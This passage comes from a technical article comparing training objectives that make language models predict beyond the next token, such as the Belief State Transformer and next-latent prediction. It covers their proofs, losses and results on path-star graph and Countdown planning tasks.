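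One would expect this interval from 100 independent comparisons, so it reflects uncertainty from the choice of stories but not differences between training runs or bias in the judge. GPT-4 might, for instance, weigh a broken sentence more heavily than a weak plot. The published code uses a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, as its default judge, so there is some doubt about which model produced the published figure.

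One of the paper's examples shows what the judge may have rewarded. The suffix begins "quickly grabbed a cloth". The BST's middle ends with "He", which connects to the suffix, while the baseline's ends with "It's getting", which does not. However, in the BST's story, a king burns his foot in a hot bath and responds by putting it back in the water.

The 64 per cent also combines the effects of the training objective, the search and the scoring. When Hu and colleagues gave the BST the baseline's search method, beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, its stories became more repetitive and its results worse. Langford attributes the advantage mainly to scoring. He says a GPT-style model evaluates a passage with the same probabilities it used to write it and so fails to detect its own mistakes, whereas the BST checks whether the passage makes the suffix likely.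 But an ordinary next-token model can do a similar check by computing the probability of the suffix given the prefix and the new middle. The baseline didn't do this, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a better hidden state from that of a better way to choose among candidates.

In a second test, the models received only a prefix. The BST used the same search with an empty suffix and scored each story by how well the previous head predicted its last tokens. Hu and colleagues chose this head because it had not generated the story, which made its scores somewhat independent. GPT-4 again preferred the BST's stories, mainly because the baseline's often stopped mid-sentence. When the next head was used for scoring instead, the BST's stories also tended to end abruptly. The previous head thus helped select better endings, but this does not show that the forward state had planned them.

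### Training cost and the improved version

The original BST predicts the next token less accurately than an ordinary transformer and trains much more slowly. A 2025 revision of the paper introduces an improved version and compares all three on TinyStories, on a single H100 GPU:

| Model | Training steps per second | Next-token loss | Previous-token loss | Encoder parameters in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
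| Ordinary transformer | 3.086 | 0.929 | – | 57 million |
| Original BST | 0.205 | 1.013 | 1.110 | 114 million |
| Improved BST | 0.801 | 0.926 | 1.268 | 57 million |

The original BST has a next-token perplexity of 2.75, against 2.53 for the ordinary model, and trains 15 times more slowly. Its loss function probably explains part of the lost accuracy. A text of 256 tokens has 32,896 prefix-suffix pairs, and only the 256 with an empty suffix (0.8 per cent) train ordinary next-token prediction. In the other pairs, the next head also receives part of the text's ending.

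The improved version samples 2 per cent of the pairs and uses one set of parameters for both encoders, with an added marker that tells the network whether it is reading a prefix or a suffix. It also has a separate head, $\mathsf{T}_{\text{GPT}}$, that predicts the next token from $h_t$ alone. Two weights, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, balance the three losses for each pair:

$$-\gamma \log \mathsf{T}_{\text{GPT}} - (1-\gamma)\big[\lambda \log \mathsf{T}_n + (1-\lambda) \log \mathsf{T}_p\big]$$

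The paper gives inconsistent values for $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. The text says that the model matched the ordinary transformer when the emphasis was shifted towards next-token prediction with $\lambda = 0.9$, but the table's caption gives $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0$. The caption is more likely to be right, because $\gamma$ is the weight on ordinary next-token prediction, while $\lambda$ only raises the weight of predictions that use a suffix. The text probably has $\lambda$ where it should have $\gamma$, but the instructions published with the code mention neither setting, so they can't confirm this.

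If the caption is right, the table describes a model whose suffix-aware next head was not trained. Such a model could not run the story search above, which uses that head to write towards a given ending. Theorem 2 would still apply, since its proof relies only on the previous head.

The repair worked for next-token accuracy, which is now practically equal to the ordinary model's. But the previous head's loss rose from 1.110 to 1.268, so the improved version is less accurate at the predictions the proof relies on. The lower weight, the shared parameters and the sampling could each have contributed. Hu and colleagues ran their path-star and story experiments with the original version, so those results don't show whether the improved version keeps the same abilities.

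Even the improved version trains much more slowly than an ordinary transformer, which has kept the BST out of larger comparisons. When Teoh and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, they measured only the BST's speed. With 10 per cent of the pairs and separate encoders, it needed 2.57 billion parameters in training and ran at 0.89 steps per second, against 3.09 for next-token training. They also excluded it from an experiment on Manhattan taxi routes, where the other models had only 88 million parameters but trained for six passes over 4.7 billion tokens. Langford said in February 2025 that work on scaling up the BST was under way, but no larger training run appears to have been published since.

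## Predicting future hidden states and summaries instead of tokens

The BST needs a second encoder and very many predictions per text to make the hidden state complete. Next-latent prediction (NextLat), which Teoh and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, has the same theoretical guarantee but adds only a small network. It trains the model to predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next token. Several other objectives also predict a vector or a summary instead of future tokens, but they cover only part of the future and lack this guarantee.

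### A small model of how the hidden state changes

The added network is called the latent dynamics model. It receives $h_t$ and the embedding of the true next token, and it predicts $h_{t+1}$. Teoh and colleagues use a plain three-layer network without attention, which computes a change and adds it to the current state:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = \Phi(h_t, x_{t+1}) = h_t + f_\psi\big(h_t, \text{Emb}(x_{t+1})\big)$$

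In "She moved to New York", the dynamics model combines the hidden state at "to" with the word "New" and must predict the vector that the full transformer computes at "New". To look further ahead, it combines its own prediction $\hat h_{t+1}$ with the next true token to predict $\hat h_{t+2}$, and continues for $d$ steps. The horizon is counted here as $d$ because $h_{t+d}$ determines the prediction of $x_{t+d+1}$.

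Training adds two losses to the next-token loss. One compares the predicted vectors with the real ones:

$$L_{\text{state}} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{SmoothL1}\big(\text{sg}[h_{t+i}],\, \hat h_{t+i}\big)$$

Smooth L1 is a squared error for small differences and an absolute error for large ones, which keeps a few large errors from dominating. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient and means that this loss treats $h_{t+i}$ as a fixed number. The other loss compares the next-token probabilities that the output head computes from the two vectors:

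$$L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{d} D\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+i})\big)$$

In the paper, both losses are averages over positions. The total loss is $L_{\text{next}} + \lambda_{\text{state}} L_{\text{state}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}} L_{\text{KL}}$, with both weights set to 1 in the largest training run. The target in $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the model's full distribution instead of the single token that came next. After "She moved to New", this target includes "Orleans" as well as "York", each with the probability the model currently gives it.

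The two losses place different requirements on the hidden state. With $d = 1$, $L_{\text{KL}}$ is minimized once $h_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ determine the distribution of $x_{t+2}$, the same condition that joint prediction requires at a horizon of one. $L_{\text{state}}$ compares the whole vector, so it also covers anything in $h_{t+1}$ that doesn't affect the prediction of $x_{t+2}$. The belief-state proof needs only $L_{\text{state}}$. When Teoh and colleagues trained with each loss separately on an arithmetic puzzle, $L_{\text{state}}$ alone produced most of the improvement over next-token training.

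### Collapse and the stop-gradient

The target $h_{t+1}$ comes from the same network that is being trained, so the network could lower $L_{\text{state}}$ by making its targets easier to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, it would output the same vector at every position, and the dynamics model could predict that vector perfectly without learning anything. The stop-gradient removes the direct incentive to collapse because the error changes the dynamics model and the state it starts from, but does not pull the target towards the prediction.

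Teoh and colleagues note that the next-token loss already rules out complete collapse, because the output head needs different vectors for different predictions. Milder forms are still possible. For example, a network could shrink all its hidden states and enlarge the output matrix by the same factor, which would reduce $L_{\text{state}}$ without changing any next-token probability. On TinyStories, removing the stop-gradient from $L_{\text{state}}$ slightly lowered both state-prediction losses, but probes predicted upcoming tokens best from models that kept it. This is consistent with mild collapse, although the experiment does not identify the cause. On the path-star task and the arithmetic puzzle, high accuracy depended on the stop-gradient.

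The value of $L_{\text{state}}$ is therefore a poor measure of how well the dynamics model works. In the 1.3-billion-parameter run, it rose near the end of training, while the tokens drafted with the dynamics model kept getting more accurate. Teoh and colleagues could not explain the rise but suggest that the scale or geometry of the hidden states may have changed.

### The belief-state theorem

Theorem 3.2 of Teoh and colleagues assumes that training has succeeded completely. For a transformer without internal randomness, this means that two equations hold for every prefix:

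$$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi(h_t, x_{t+1}) = h_{t+1}$$

The theorem states that every $h_t$ is then a belief state. The proof starts at the end of the text and works backwards:

1. At position $T-1$, only $x_T$ remains. The output head computes its correct distribution from $h_{T-1}$, so $h_{T-1}$ is a belief state.
2. Suppose that $h_{t+1}$ is a belief state. Starting from $h_t$, draw $x_{t+1}$ with the output head and compute $h_{t+1}$ with the dynamics model. By assumption, $h_{t+1}$ is enough to draw the rest of the text correctly, so $h_t$ is a belief state too.
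3. Apply step 2 at $T-2$, then at $T-3$, and so on to the beginning.

As an equation, step 2 is

$$P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; P\big(x_{t+2}, \ldots, x_T \mid \Phi(h_t, x_{t+1})\big).$$

The right-hand side depends on the earlier text only through $h_t$. A sampler can therefore start from $h_t$, decode a token, update the state and repeat, without using the earlier text again.

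This loop is a recurrent network. Teoh and colleagues describe NextLat with $d = 1$ as training a transformer and a recurrent network together. The transformer computes all the hidden states in one pass, so the recurrent network can learn from every position at once instead of processing the text step by step.

They tested the loop on a task that requires tracking the order of five objects as the input rearranges them. A two-layer transformer trained on 12-token sequences failed on longer ones, as did one trained directly on 36 tokens. The dynamics model, given only the transformer's hidden state for the first token, was more than 95 per cent accurate at 36 tokens. So a dynamics model can learn an update rule that outperforms the transformer it learned from, at least on a task whose state is small and exact.

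In the two-bit example, where the bits match after A and differ after B, the theorem requires the hidden state at N to contain whether the letter was A or B. The next token is 0 after AN0 and 1 after BN0, so the next-token loss requires different hidden states for these two prefixes. If AN and BN had the same state, the dynamics model would receive identical inputs, namely that state and the bit 0, and would have to predict two different targets with one vector. The best such vector would be their midpoint, which would leave $L_{\text{state}}$ above zero and $L_{\text{KL}}$ at least 0.69 at that position.

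### Why a horizon of one is enough

If the texts have a second neutral token, so that they begin ANN or BNN, joint prediction with a horizon of one lets the state at the first N drop the letter. NextLat with the same horizon does not:

- After ANN0 and BNN0, the next tokens differ, so the hidden states must differ.
- The state at the second N has to predict those states, so it must contain the letter.
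- The state at the first N has to predict the state at the second N, which contains the letter, so it must contain the letter as well.

The requirement can extend back any distance because the target at each step is a vector that must itself contain everything needed later. In the letter to Maria, the requirement extends from the closing line back to the greeting.

Teoh and colleagues also work out when joint prediction over a limited window is enough to produce belief states. A horizon of $k-1$ is enough if the source of texts is $k$-observable, meaning that any two prefixes with the same joint distribution over the next $k$ tokens also have the same distribution over the entire future. The two-bit texts are 3-observable but not 2-observable, since the next two tokens after A and after B have the same distribution. Each additional neutral token raises the required $k$ by one. For long documents,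 $k$ could be in the thousands, which makes the condition impractical.

However, the theorem describes the end of training. Until the state at the second N records the letter, $L_{\text{state}}$ does not train the state at the first N to record it. This training signal has to spread backwards over many updates, and each step adds some error. Shared parameters help, because a rule the model learns at one position for carrying a name forward also applies at the others. A longer horizon gives earlier states a more direct signal, which is why Teoh and colleagues still use one in some experiments.

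The argument also depends on the dynamics model having no access to earlier hidden states. Teoh and colleagues expect larger models to need a more powerful dynamics model, perhaps a module like DeepSeek-V3's. With full attention, that module could retrieve the letter from its original position, so the state at N would not need to contain it. Teoh and colleagues propose restricting attention to the last $w$ hidden states. The theorem then applies to those $w$ vectors jointly, so with $w = 2$ the state at N could still omit the letter if the previous state contained it.

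### Complete but not necessarily compact

The NextLat paper's theorem doesn't prove that the hidden states are compact, although the paper's title refers to "compact world models". If $h_t$ were large enough to hold a verbatim copy of the text so far and the next-token probabilities, every loss could reach its minimum without any compression. The output head could read off the probabilities, and the dynamics model could append the new token to the copy and compute the new probabilities from the result.

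The same copy would satisfy the BST's theorem, since the BST's loss doesn't favour a minimal state either. Both theorems show that the state is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

NextLat can even encourage the model to keep useless information. Suppose the letter to Maria has a date at the top that never matters again. If a hidden state on the second page contains the date, the model can predict that state better from the previous one if the previous one contains the date too. The same is true of each earlier state, back to the top of the letter. Dropping the date from every state would lower the loss just as much.

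The networks' limited size puts some pressure on the hidden states to be compact. The hidden states in the largest NextLat model have 2,048 numbers, so a long text doesn't fit. The size of the dynamics model probably matters more. If it received a verbatim copy, its three layers would have to compute the next prediction from the raw text, which takes the transformer 22 layers. Updating a summary is much easier. On a taxi route, for example, the dynamics model can combine the current street corner with the next turn and ignore how the taxi got there. Teoh and colleagues report that smaller dimensions helped on some tasks, but they did not study the effect systematically.

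The stop-gradient weakens this pressure. It keeps the loss from directly changing a target to remove details that the previous state fails to predict, so those details can disappear only indirectly, when updates for other positions change the shared parameters. In tests on taxi routes, NextLat's hidden states were more compact than those of ordinary transformers, but the model still often produced different continuations for two routes that ended at the same corner.

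### Which tokens will come, and in what order

The remaining objectives give up the guarantee and train the model to predict a simplified version of the future. Separate heads can miss an informative token that is far away, because a model can't have a head for every position. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) address this with future summary prediction, which uses one extra head whatever the length of the summary.

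In its simpler form, the summary is a bag of words. The target has one entry $a_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if that token occurs anywhere among $x_{t+2}, \ldots, x_{t+\tau}$ and 0 otherwise. The head produces a score $z_i$ for each entry, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The loss is a weighted binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{bag}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} w(i)\,\big[a_i \log \sigma(z_i) + (1-a_i)\log(1-\sigma(z_i))\big]$$

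The weights $w(i)$ can emphasize distinctive tokens over common ones such as "the". Mahajan and colleagues tested $\tau = 12$ and $\tau = 100$, which correspond to horizons of 11 and 99. The head is a transformer block, so, like Meta's heads, it can also attend to earlier positions.

A perfect solution gives the probability that each token appears at least once in the window. It doesn't have to encode which tokens appear together or in what order. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same target, although separate heads would distinguish them.

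Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, keep the order but not the exact positions. They argue that predicting a distant token exactly is too difficult to be a useful extra task. In token order prediction, each vocabulary token gets the score $W - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the distance to its next occurrence and $W$ is the window size. Tokens that do not occur in the window get a score of minus infinity. If $y_t$ is the vector of scores, the loss is

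$$L_{\text{order}} = -\sum_t \text{softmax}(y_t) \cdot \log \text{softmax}(U_{\text{order}}\, h_t).$$

The matrix $U_{\text{order}}$ is the only addition to the model. Since it reads $h_t$ directly, whatever the prediction requires must be in that vector.

Suppose $W = 4$ and the next tokens are "the", "cat", "the", "mat". The scores are 3 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "mat"; the second "the" doesn't change the score for "the". The softmax turns these scores into target weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

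Because of the exponential in the softmax, almost all of the training signal comes from the nearest few tokens, even though Zuhri and colleagues set the window to the full sequence length. If the window is long and all the upcoming tokens are different, the next token gets a weight of 0.63, the first four together get 0.98, and the tenth gets less than 0.0001.

They argue that ordering is easier than exact prediction because a small model has a lower loss on ordering than the average loss over 16 separate heads. This is weak evidence because the two losses have different targets and minimum values. The ordering task requires only the average of these weights over all possible continuations, which mixes the probabilities of tokens at different distances into one list.

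The two-bit example shows what the two objectives can detect. The table gives the ideal predictions, with windows that reach the end of the text:

| Text so far | Bag of words: probability that 0 appears, that 1 appears | Token order: average weight on N, 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.731, 0.134, 0.134 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0.665, 0.167, 0.167 |
| AN | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| BN | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

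At the opening letter, both objectives force the model to distinguish A from B, whereas training separate heads does not. The bag of words after B always contains both bits, while the bag after A contains one of them twice. At N, the ideal predictions are again the same for A and B, so the hidden state there can lose the letter just before it becomes useful.

### A summary written by a backward model

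A bag-of-words target includes every future token, useful or not, and distinguishes them only by weight. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the drawback with artificial texts made of independent groups, each with three "siblings" followed by their "parent". After the model reads the first sibling, the rest of that group is useful to predict, but the later groups are unrelated. In their experiments, the bag of words sped up learning only when a text had few groups.

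They therefore train a second language model that reads texts from right to left. Its hidden state after reading from the end of the text back to $x_{t+2}$, written $r_{t+2}$, becomes the summary. The forward model's extra head produces a vector $A_t$ and is trained with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{rev}} = \sum_t \|A_t - r_{t+2}\|^2$$

This version learned faster than next-token training for every number of groups tested, but it roughly doubles the training computation because the backward model is as large as the forward one and trains for as many steps.

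The target covers the whole remaining text, but the backward model is trained only to predict the adjacent token, $x_{t+1}$, from what follows. Theorem 3 of Hu and colleagues therefore applies with the direction of the text reversed, so the model's hidden state can be perfect for predicting that token and still omit most of the distant text. Mahajan and colleagues regard this selectivity as an advantage because it filters out information that is irrelevant to nearby tokens.

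The squared error loses more information. The forward model can't predict which continuation will follow, so its best prediction is the average of $r_{t+2}$ over the possible continuations. In the two-bit example, the target at N depends only on the second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either letter. The average is the same for both letters, so the objective does not require the model to represent the letter at N.

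### Predicting the model's own later states without the tokens between

*LightMTP*, published in October 2026, avoids the backward model by using the forward model's own later states as targets, as NextLat does. A two-layer network reads $h_t$ and predicts the vector at position $t+k$ in an intermediate layer. The default is $k = 4$ and layer 16 of 24. One variant predicts only that vector, and another predicts the vectors at all positions from $t+1$ to $t+k$ at once. For each predicted vector $\hat v$ and target $v$, the loss is

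$$1 - \frac{\hat v \cdot v}{\|\hat v\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. The loss ignores their lengths, so shrinking the vectors would not reduce it. The extra network adds at most 1 per cent to the number of parameters and never computes scores over the vocabulary.

A stop-gradient again keeps the loss from pulling the targets towards the predictions. A cosine loss can still be low merely because the vectors share a large common component and so point in similar directions. Some LightMTP models therefore add a penalty on the length of the average target vector in a text, computed after scaling each vector to length 1. This average has length 1 if all the vectors point the same way and is close to 0 if they are spread out. The penalty made upcoming tokens easier to read from the hidden states but worsened ordinary language modelling.

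LightMTP differs from NextLat mainly in that it does not supply the tokens in between. It is meant to teach the model to anticipate the future rather than how one state leads to the next, but the belief-state proof no longer applies. Consider the state at N again, and suppose that the target, the final hidden state one step ahead, is a vector $u$ when the second bit will be 0 and $v$ when it will be 1. After either AN or BN, the first bit can be 0 or 1, so the target is $u$ or $v$ with equal probability. The best prediction is therefore the average direction of $u$ and $v$, whichever letter came first. NextLat also supplies the first bit, so the letter determines the target. After a 0, for example, the target is $u$ if the text began with A and $v$ if it began with B.

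An intermediate layer may contain more information than the final one. If attention has copied the letter into the target vector, the averages after AN and BN can differ, and the state at N then has to encode the letter. The information LightMTP requires in $h_t$ therefore depends on the contents of the target layer.

*NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loss for a more limited purpose. In next implicit token prediction, a small network takes $h_t$ and predicts the next token's vector in one of the model's early layers. That vector represents the token's meaning in context, so "bank" has different targets in a sentence about a river and in one about a loan. Zhang and colleagues argue that next-token training constrains $h_t$ mainly along the direction that raises the correct token's score, and that the added loss constrains the other directions too. But the added loss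 does not require $h_t$ to contain anything about tokens after the next one, beyond what the early-layer vector reveals about them.

They report that the loss fell to 0.04 in a 9-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.96. That similarity is surprisingly high, given how often the next word is uncertain. The early-layer vectors of different tokens probably share a large common component, which would make much of the target easy to predict without identifying the token.

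## Results on planning problems

A model that predicts well only one token ahead may fail at problems whose first step depends on the last. Researchers have tested the newer objectives mostly on small artificial problems of this kind. Several papers use the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024.

### One path-star problem, step by step

A path-star graph has a centre with several arms leading outwards. Each node has a random number as its name, and apart from the centre no node belongs to more than one arm. The model reads the list of edges in shuffled order, then the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. Here is a problem with three arms:

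- edges: 7→45, 12→5, 40→9, 22→18, 12→31, 9→27, 5→22, 31→7, 12→40
- start and goal: 12 and 18
- correct path: 12, 5, 22, 18

The problem is easiest to solve backwards, because only 22 leads to 18, only 5 leads to 22, and 5 is next to the centre. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must find the whole route before it writes the 5.

During training, teacher forcing supplies the true path up to each prediction:

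| True path so far | Node to predict | What is enough to predict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 5 | Knowing which of the three arms ends at 18 |
| 12, 5 | 22 | Finding the edge that starts at 5 |
| 12, 5, 22 | 18 | Finding the edge that starts at 22 |

The last two predictions require no planning, because every node after the centre has at most one outgoing edge. A model that guesses the arm and then follows the edges has a loss of 1.10 on the first step and zero on the others. It predicts 78 per cent of the nodes correctly on average but solves only a third of the problems. With two arms and paths of 20 nodes, the same strategy predicts 97 per cent of the nodes correctly and solves half of the problems.

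Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. When the model generates a path on its own, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so its accuracy is one divided by the number of arms. When it picks the wrong arm, the only mistake is the first step. The later steps follow that arm correctly, so errors don't build up over a long answer.

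The path-star failure also differs from the one in Theorem 3 of Hu and colleagues, which concerns a model that predicts the next token perfectly but has an incomplete hidden state. In the path-star task, predicting the next token after the centre already requires the plan, so a perfect next-token predictor would solve every problem, but training doesn't produce one.

### The link to parity

Once a model has learned to follow edges, only the first step still produces a loss. Hu and colleagues prove that learning this step is at least as hard as learning parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Parity is notoriously difficult for gradient-based training. Flipping any bit flips the answer, so a predictor that ignores even one bit is right only half the time, and small improvements in how a model processes the string do not lower its loss.

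The proof turns a string of $n-1$ bits into a graph with two arms. The nodes have the names $-n$ to $n$, and the centre, 0, leads to both 1 and −1. For each $i$ from 1 to $n-1$, the $i$-th bit determines how the arms continue:

- If the bit is 0, $i$ leads to $i+1$ and $-i$ leads to $-(i+1)$.
- If the bit is 1, the arms cross: $i$ leads to $-(i+1)$ and $-i$ leads to $i+1$.

The goal is $n$. The path to $n$ begins with 1 if the arms cross an even number of times and with −1 otherwise. For the bits 101, the path to 4 is 0, 1, −2, −3, 4, which begins with 1 because the string has two ones. Anything that can pick the right first step can therefore compute the parity of the bits.

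The difficulty is optimisation, not capacity. Hu and colleagues cite earlier results showing that a transformer can represent a solution, and practically the same network does learn solutions when trained with other objectives.

However, parity cannot be the whole explanation. The smallest graph in the experiments has two arms and paths of five nodes, which corresponds to a string of three bits. There are only eight such strings, and a model can easily learn them by gradient training. The parity argument therefore better explains why longer paths should be harder than why the short ones fail. The proof also uses graphs with fixed names, but in the real task the names and the order of the edges change every time. The model therefore also has to learn to look up edges backwards, and the edge-following steps train it only to look them up forwards.

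### Predicting from the end of the path

The Belief State Transformer (BST) has an additional head that predicts the token before a given suffix. When the prefix ends at the centre node, 12, this head must predict 22 if the suffix is 18, and 5 if the suffix is 22, 18. These predictions never require choosing between arms, since each node has only one edge leading into it. The head has access to the graph only through the hidden state at 12, so that state has to contain the path or enough of the edge list to reconstruct it. Hu and colleagues argue that the next-token head can then easily extract the 5. Their argument makes the result plausible but doesn't prove that training will produce such a state.

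Removing either the previous-token loss or the backward encoder made the BST go back to guessing among the arms. The backward encoder presumably matters because a head that receives no suffix can't tell which of the later tokens to predict.

Giving an ordinary transformer extra information about the path did not have the same effect. Hu and colleagues tried one baseline that replaced the goal with a node partway along the correct arm, which should make the first step easier to learn, and another that used fill-in-the-middle training with part of the path's ending. Both performed poorly, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was still too easily available.

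Another baseline was Bachmann and Nagarajan's "teacherless" training, which replaces the true path in the model's input with dummy tokens and has the model predict the entire path at once. This removes the shortcut completely, because the model has no previous node from which to follow an edge. Models trained this way solved the graph with two arms and five-node paths but failed with five arms or 20-node paths, so removing the shortcut evidently isn't enough when the search itself is hard to learn.

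### Results under different conditions

Teoh and colleagues tested the BST and next-latent prediction (NextLat) under conditions closer to the original ones. Below, a "5 × 5" graph is one with five arms and paths of five nodes, counting the centre.

| | Hu and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible node names | 50 | 100 |
| Training graphs | 8 million | 200,000 |
| Graphs tested | 2 × 5, 5 × 5, 2 × 20 | 2 × 10, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 |
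| BST | Solves all three | Solves 2 × 10 and 5 × 5, begins to fail on 7 × 7 |
| Whole path at once | Solves only 2 × 5 | Not tested |
| NextLat | Not tested | Close to 100% on all three |

The figure of 8 million comes from the BST paper's appendix, according to which training ran for 100 epochs in under two hours on one GPU. If an epoch means one pass through all the graphs, the model would have had to process more than 110,000 graphs per second, which seems too fast. Teoh and colleagues describe the same experiments as using fresh graphs in every batch. Either way, the BST had at least 40 times as many different graphs to learn from in its own paper as in the later experiments, where each model went through its 200,000 graphs about 51 times.

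Teoh and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the BST and joint multi-token prediction (JTP) to this harder setting. The two papers' BST results don't directly conflict, because the BST solved the 5 × 5 graph in both and Hu and colleagues never tried 7 × 7. The papers also used different networks. Hu and colleagues' had six layers of width 768, and Teoh and colleagues' had twelve of width 384. Training the BST on 7 × 7 graphs with more examples would help show whether it failed because of the size of the graph or the shortage of data.

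NextLat's result is impressive because it held over five random seeds and did not need the large supply of graphs. The comparison was also fair to the separate heads and JTP, since Teoh and colleagues set the horizon so that the predictions at the centre reached the goal. They suggest that predicting hidden states extracts more from each example and is less prone to shortcuts than predicting tokens, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

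Mamba, a recurrent language model, has to compress the past into its state, yet Bachmann and Nagarajan found that it fails on path-star graphs when trained on next-token prediction. In a smaller experiment relevant to the role of belief states, Teoh and colleagues added the NextLat loss to Mamba and significantly raised its success rate on 5 × 5 graphs. Because the recurrent architecture did not solve the problem but changing the loss helped, I would not conclude from the path-star results that transformers fail because they can look up earlier tokens.

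### Whether the task is too peculiar

The path-star task has one hard decision, and its other steps are trivial. Critics have questioned whether failure on it is good evidence about next-token training in general. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund showed that models can learn the task with teacher forcing under other conditions. For example, training on several copies of the same graph with different goals helps, because the model has to learn how the goal affects the answer. In a 2025 follow-up, he traced the failure to too much supervision, since the easy steps absorb the training signal, and presented several ways for ordinary next-token models to solve the task.

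Bachmann and Nagarajan had found that next-token training works if the model writes the path in reverse, because each step back from the goal is a lookup with a single answer. Next-token training fails when the model must write the path forward, the path contains a hidden choice, and a shortcut lets the model predict every other step.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used problems without the shortcut to compare next-token training with training that adds separate heads for several future tokens. Only the next-token head generated the answers. On path-star graphs with two arms and paths of five nodes, next-token training stayed at 50 per cent accuracy regardless of the amount of data. Adding one extra head was enough to reach 100 per cent with 500,000 training examples.

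They then replaced the star with a binary tree, so the model had to choose between two branches at every intermediate node and could no longer infer the next node from the true path so far. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn the task, and they improved with more data and larger model sizes. Models with the extra heads still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. These results suggest that the complete failure on path-star graphs depends on the shortcut, but that the extra heads help even without it.

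### A circuit that works backwards

Huang and colleagues explain that advantage with a proof about a very small transformer. It has two attention layers and solves graphs with two arms and paths of three nodes, so it only has to find the node in the middle. One of their examples has the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The answer is 6. A trained model finds it as follows:

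1. At the start node, the first layer looks one token back and fetches the goal, 0.
2. At the 0 in the edge 6→0, the first layer also looks one token back and fetches 6.
3. At the start node, the second layer searches the edge list for the goal, finds that 0 and reads off the 6 stored with it.

Both training objectives allow this solution, but they differ in how easily gradient descent reaches it. In the simplified model, the extra head reads the output of the first layer directly. Its target is the goal, which always comes just before the start node, so the first layer learns to look one token back. The second layer then only has to learn to match the goal with the edge list.

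In next-token training, the error signal reaches the first layer through the second, which initially averages over all positions. The middle node appears somewhere in the edge list but never just before the start node. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient therefore moves the first layer's attention away from the one position it needs to attend to.

The proof depends heavily on the simplifications. The two layers learn one after the other, and the extra head bypasses the second layer, whereas Meta's heads sit above the whole trunk. The paths also have only three nodes, so the extra head's target is a copy of the goal. On a five-node path, a single extra head at the centre has to predict the third node instead, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment in which one extra head reached 100 per cent. After the middle node, the circuit would also wrongly produce the middle node again.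 Huang and colleagues acknowledge an error at that step, but this is inconsistent with their statement that the total loss approaches zero.

Huang and colleagues found better evidence that something similar happens in larger models. They saw the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms and paths of five nodes. The explanation is also consistent with the BST's results, since its previous-token head is trained directly to predict backwards from the goal.

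### Countdown

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle with a much larger choice of moves. The model must combine four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 23 from 14, 83, 88 and 91 in three steps: 83 − 14 = 69, 91 − 88 = 3 and 69 / 3 = 23. A bad first equation can make the target unreachable, even if all the later arithmetic is correct.

Teoh and colleagues trained 12-layer models on 500,000 problems and held back a tenth of the targets for testing. Every model had eight pause tokens before the answer in which to plan. Next-token training solved 33.1 per cent of the test problems and the BST 42.3 per cent. For the other objectives, the result depended on the horizon:

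| Horizon | Separate heads | JTP | NextLat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39.2% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 49.4% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 57.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% |

NextLat's lead over separate heads shrinks from 15.6 points at a horizon of one to 1.4 points at a horizon of eight. Separate heads can therefore make up most of the difference by predicting further ahead. NextLat does well with a short horizon, which fits the theory. But the longest horizon tested covers only about half of an answer, so separate heads came close to NextLat without any guarantee of a complete hidden state.

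The ranking also departs from the theory in other ways. The BST has as strong a guarantee as NextLat, but did worse than separate heads with a horizon of four. JTP, unlike separate heads, can represent dependence between future tokens, but this didn't improve its results on this task.

Testing NextLat's two additional losses separately, both at a horizon of one, gave results more in line with the theory. With only the loss on next-token probabilities, accuracy was 38.2 per cent, close to that of JTP and separate heads. Accuracy was 50.7 per cent with only the loss on hidden states, the loss the belief-state proof requires.

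Teoh and colleagues found that most errors occur in the third equation, where a model that cannot reach the target with its remaining numbers writes the target anyway. Left with 69 and 4 and a target of 23, it might claim that 69 / 4 = 23. At a horizon of one, NextLat's third equation was valid in 54.8 per cent of cases and the BST's in 42.3 per cent, the same figures as their overall accuracy. The bad arithmetic probably results from a mistake one or two equations earlier.

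### A second comparison on Countdown

*LightMTP* repeats the experiment with a different transformer and a wider choice of objectives, over three seeds each. Its horizons differ slightly between methods because Meta's count includes the next token:

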